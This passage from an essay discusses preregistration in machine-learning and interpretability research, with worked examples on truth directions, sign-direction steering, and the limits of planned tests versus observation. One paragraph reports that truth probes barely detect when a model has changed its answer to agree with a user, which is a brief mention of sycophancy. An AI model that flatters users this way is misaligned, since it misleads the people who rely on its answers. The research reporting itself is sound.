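- The true and false statements differ only in truth. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), truth in ordinary text is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim appears. The researchers therefore pair each true statement with a false one of the same form, using equally common words.
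- The shift works through a pathway that the model normally uses. To stress this assumption, they replace each activation's position along the direction with the average position. If the model relies on the direction, its judgments should get worse.

Finally, the plan says how the researchers will interpret the ways in which the test could go wrong.

| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Answers flip for cities and chemistry but not for new topics | The theory, which says one direction serves every topic |
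| Answers flip for "Paris is in France" but not for "Paris is not in Spain" | The theory, unless it was limited in advance to statements without "not" |
| Nothing flips, though a shift known to change the model's answers still works | The theory, or the assumption that the researchers found the right direction |
| Nothing flips, and the known shift doesn't work either | The assumption that the method can change answers in this model |
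| Random directions flip nearly as many answers | The measure, because flips mostly reflect disruption |
| The model says "no" to both questions | The measure, because the shift promotes a word |
| Answers flip as predicted, but averaging out the direction does no harm | The assumption about pathways, unless backup components took over |

The plan doesn't completely solve Duhem's problem. In the third row, the researchers can't tell whether no truth direction exists or they failed to find one. But after seeing the result, they can no longer decide, for example, that negated statements were never part of the theory.

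*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones because the models represented truth in two dimensions.

Other published results suggest that the theory would probably fail in this form. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) in the language model Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on all five, and on several kinds of lying, worked well for all of them. But steering the model along a general direction of this sort made it slightly less confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident.

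Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what researchers can read from it, and acknowledge that it may play no part in making the model's answers truthful. General truth directions exist under their definition, but the ones they found would not count under the definition in the plan. Both definitions are reasonable, but a researcher who had not chosen between them in advance could test for the first kind of direction and let readers believe the second kind had been found.

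The plan should also specify whether the theory covers lies. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements performed close to chance (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing) at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, followed a similar plan for a narrower claim. Language models sometimes write a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, in an otherwise correct calculation. The researchers wanted to know where in the network this happens and whether they could reverse it by changing the activations along one "sign direction". They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the criteria for success. They then scored their predictions on 2,253 new cases, and 23 of the 29 preregistered checks passed.

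In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction corrected 13 of 14 calculus errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus sign. It made none of 72 correct plus signs wrong, and random directions had no effect. But subtracting the direction also made correct minus signs wrong, so the direction represents the minus sign rather than the mistake.

The most informative result came from the language model Phi-4, where the same intervention corrected almost none of the errors. Phi-4 also selects the sign in its last layers, but about 15 layers contribute to the choice, and the written sign leads by a much wider margin. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that finding where a model makes a decision doesn't show that anyone can change it there. Without a fixed plan, researchers in their position might have increased the shift until Phi-4's output changed, or left Phi-4 out of the paper.

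*Before the Choice* (2026) shows how a strict plan can keep a weak result from being reported as a finding. The study looked for signs that a language model's activations anticipate what it will do later, and its plan required a probe to do better than each of four simpler methods. The probe beat only one of them, by 2 percentage points. In another comparison, the simpler method was right about 20% of the time and the probe about 2%. The researchers therefore skipped the later stages of the study and claimed no level of evidence for the theory, though under a less strict plan they could have made the one successful comparison their main result.

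However, machine-learning researchers mean different things by "preregistered". *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used a public registry, which readers can check, but the researchers had already seen some of one model's results, as they disclosed. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) used time-stamped private files, so readers have to take the researchers' word for the dates.

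An earlier experiment came closer to Registered Reports. For a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, researchers submitted proposals without results. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, written for a repeat of the event, the organisers complain that the field treats "performance as a proxy for scientific progress". Papers that beat the best previous score get published, while other groups unknowingly repeat unreported failures. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers from the first workshop.

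In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) preregistered their prediction that a network whose connections share a small number of learning rules would adapt better to new situations than one in which every connection has its own rule. The network with shared rules performed poorly. The workshop published the paper anyway, as preregistration is supposed to ensure. But the researchers think the training procedure may have failed, because it had to find the rules and assign them to connections at the same time. Other researchers reduced the number of rules by a different method. The test therefore didn't establish whether the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption about training was wrong.

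Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have discussed similar reforms. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, drafted preregistration questions for NLP studies and argued for Registered Reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) discussed whether the field should require preregistration.

### When plans are vague or nobody follows them

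A written plan is little use if it is too vague to rule anything out. O'Mahony expected hypotheses to be easier to identify in Registered Reports than in ordinary articles, but found no difference. She also cites a study of preregistrations in which agreement on how many hypotheses a plan contained was sometimes only 14%.

Researchers also sometimes ignore their plans. Bennett and colleagues looked at 2,006 sports science articles published in 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. Of the 134 preregistered articles with a hypothesis, 93 (69%) stated one that differed from the registration or was missing from it. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of preregistered articles and 57% of the others, a much smaller gap than the one for Registered Reports. After Hofman and colleagues taught them about preregistration, three of the six PhD students still described going back to the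 test data to improve a disappointing result.

These are better reasons to distrust the label "preregistered" than to give up on plans. Bennett and colleagues could find the changed hypotheses only because the registrations existed. In articles without a registration, readers can't tell whether the hypotheses changed. Journals can also enforce a plan, as they do for Registered Reports, and this enforcement may explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

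Changing a preregistered plan is not always bad. Bennett and colleagues preregistered their own study but checked the classification of every article instead of the planned 10%, because they thought the initial error rate was too high. They disclosed the change in the paper. They also reported that one of their predictions had failed, as they had expected 15–25% of articles to be preregistered but found that 10% were.

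In machine learning, a plan can be harder to ignore because most of the experiment is a program. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) recorded a digital fingerprint of every script, and its analysis stops if a script no longer matches its fingerprint. This keeps the researchers from changing the analysis without noticing, but readers still can't verify the plan's date because the files are in a private repository.

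A more basic objection, and a worry Scheel and colleagues share, is that preregistration can't rescue a weak theory. If researchers have to say what would refute a theory that doesn't imply anything definite, they will choose an arbitrary number, and preregistration will just replace one empty ritual with another. The best reply is that researchers who can't say how large an effect to expect, or which result would count against their theory, learn from the blanks in their plan that they aren't ready to test it. But this only helps if they are free to stop and do the groundwork. If a journal or supervisor insists on a completed form, they will fill it in even if they aren't ready.

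### Looking before measuring

Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is too young a field to rely mainly on planned tests. Researchers in a mature field know which few hypotheses are plausible and can often find one number that distinguishes them, but in a young field the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations of the sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no test of the listed explanations would have revealed the omission. Olah and Jermyn therefore want researchers to spend much of their time looking at networks in detail, and to be suspicious of summary numbers. When their own team looked at features, it discovered that good scores for the tanh penalty had been misleading.

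Olah and Jermyn also say that researchers can trust such an observation when it shows a pattern so rich that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. They call this "the signal of structure". When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, he didn't need a significance test. His observation would stand even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them. Their example from interpretability is the image network InceptionV1, in which the connections between curve-detecting neurons form a pattern too orderly to be an accident.

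This is a strong argument against requiring a preregistered hypothesis for every study. Picking the most striking of 20 weak correlations is misleading because chance often produces a striking one. A detailed picture of cells practically never arises by chance, however long someone looks.

A rich pattern shows only that there is structure somewhere. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that some saliency maps mostly reflect the structure of the original photograph. To support a theory, the pattern also has to be more likely under that theory than under its rivals. Hooke could be sure that cork is full of tiny compartments, but he couldn't tell what they were for by looking at them.

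Scheel and colleagues would agree with much of the case for observation. They describe how, in the early eighteenth century, Charles Dufay tried to electrify one material after another and varied the distance between objects, without a theory to test. He eventually proposed that there were two kinds of electricity, and that objects with the same kind repel each other. They also reject strictly dividing research into exploration and confirmation, because pilot studies and work on measures are neither.

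Researchers can use both approaches if they keep track of which is which. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how language models handle the intermediate numbers in a calculation, labels every analysis. Some are preregistered. For others, the researchers had already seen earlier data but wrote down how they would interpret the result before running the analysis. The rest are exploratory or pilot work. Readers can then give a surprising exploratory result due attention without mistaking it for a prediction that came true.

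The main drawback of this split is that a pattern found in one set of data needs a fresh set to confirm it. In psychology, that can mean recruiting hundreds more people or, for a study like the one of British teenagers, waiting years. Researchers who study a language model can usually write or generate new inputs in a day. If they find what looks like a truth direction while examining statements about cities, they can keep that direction unchanged and test it on statements about sport the next day.
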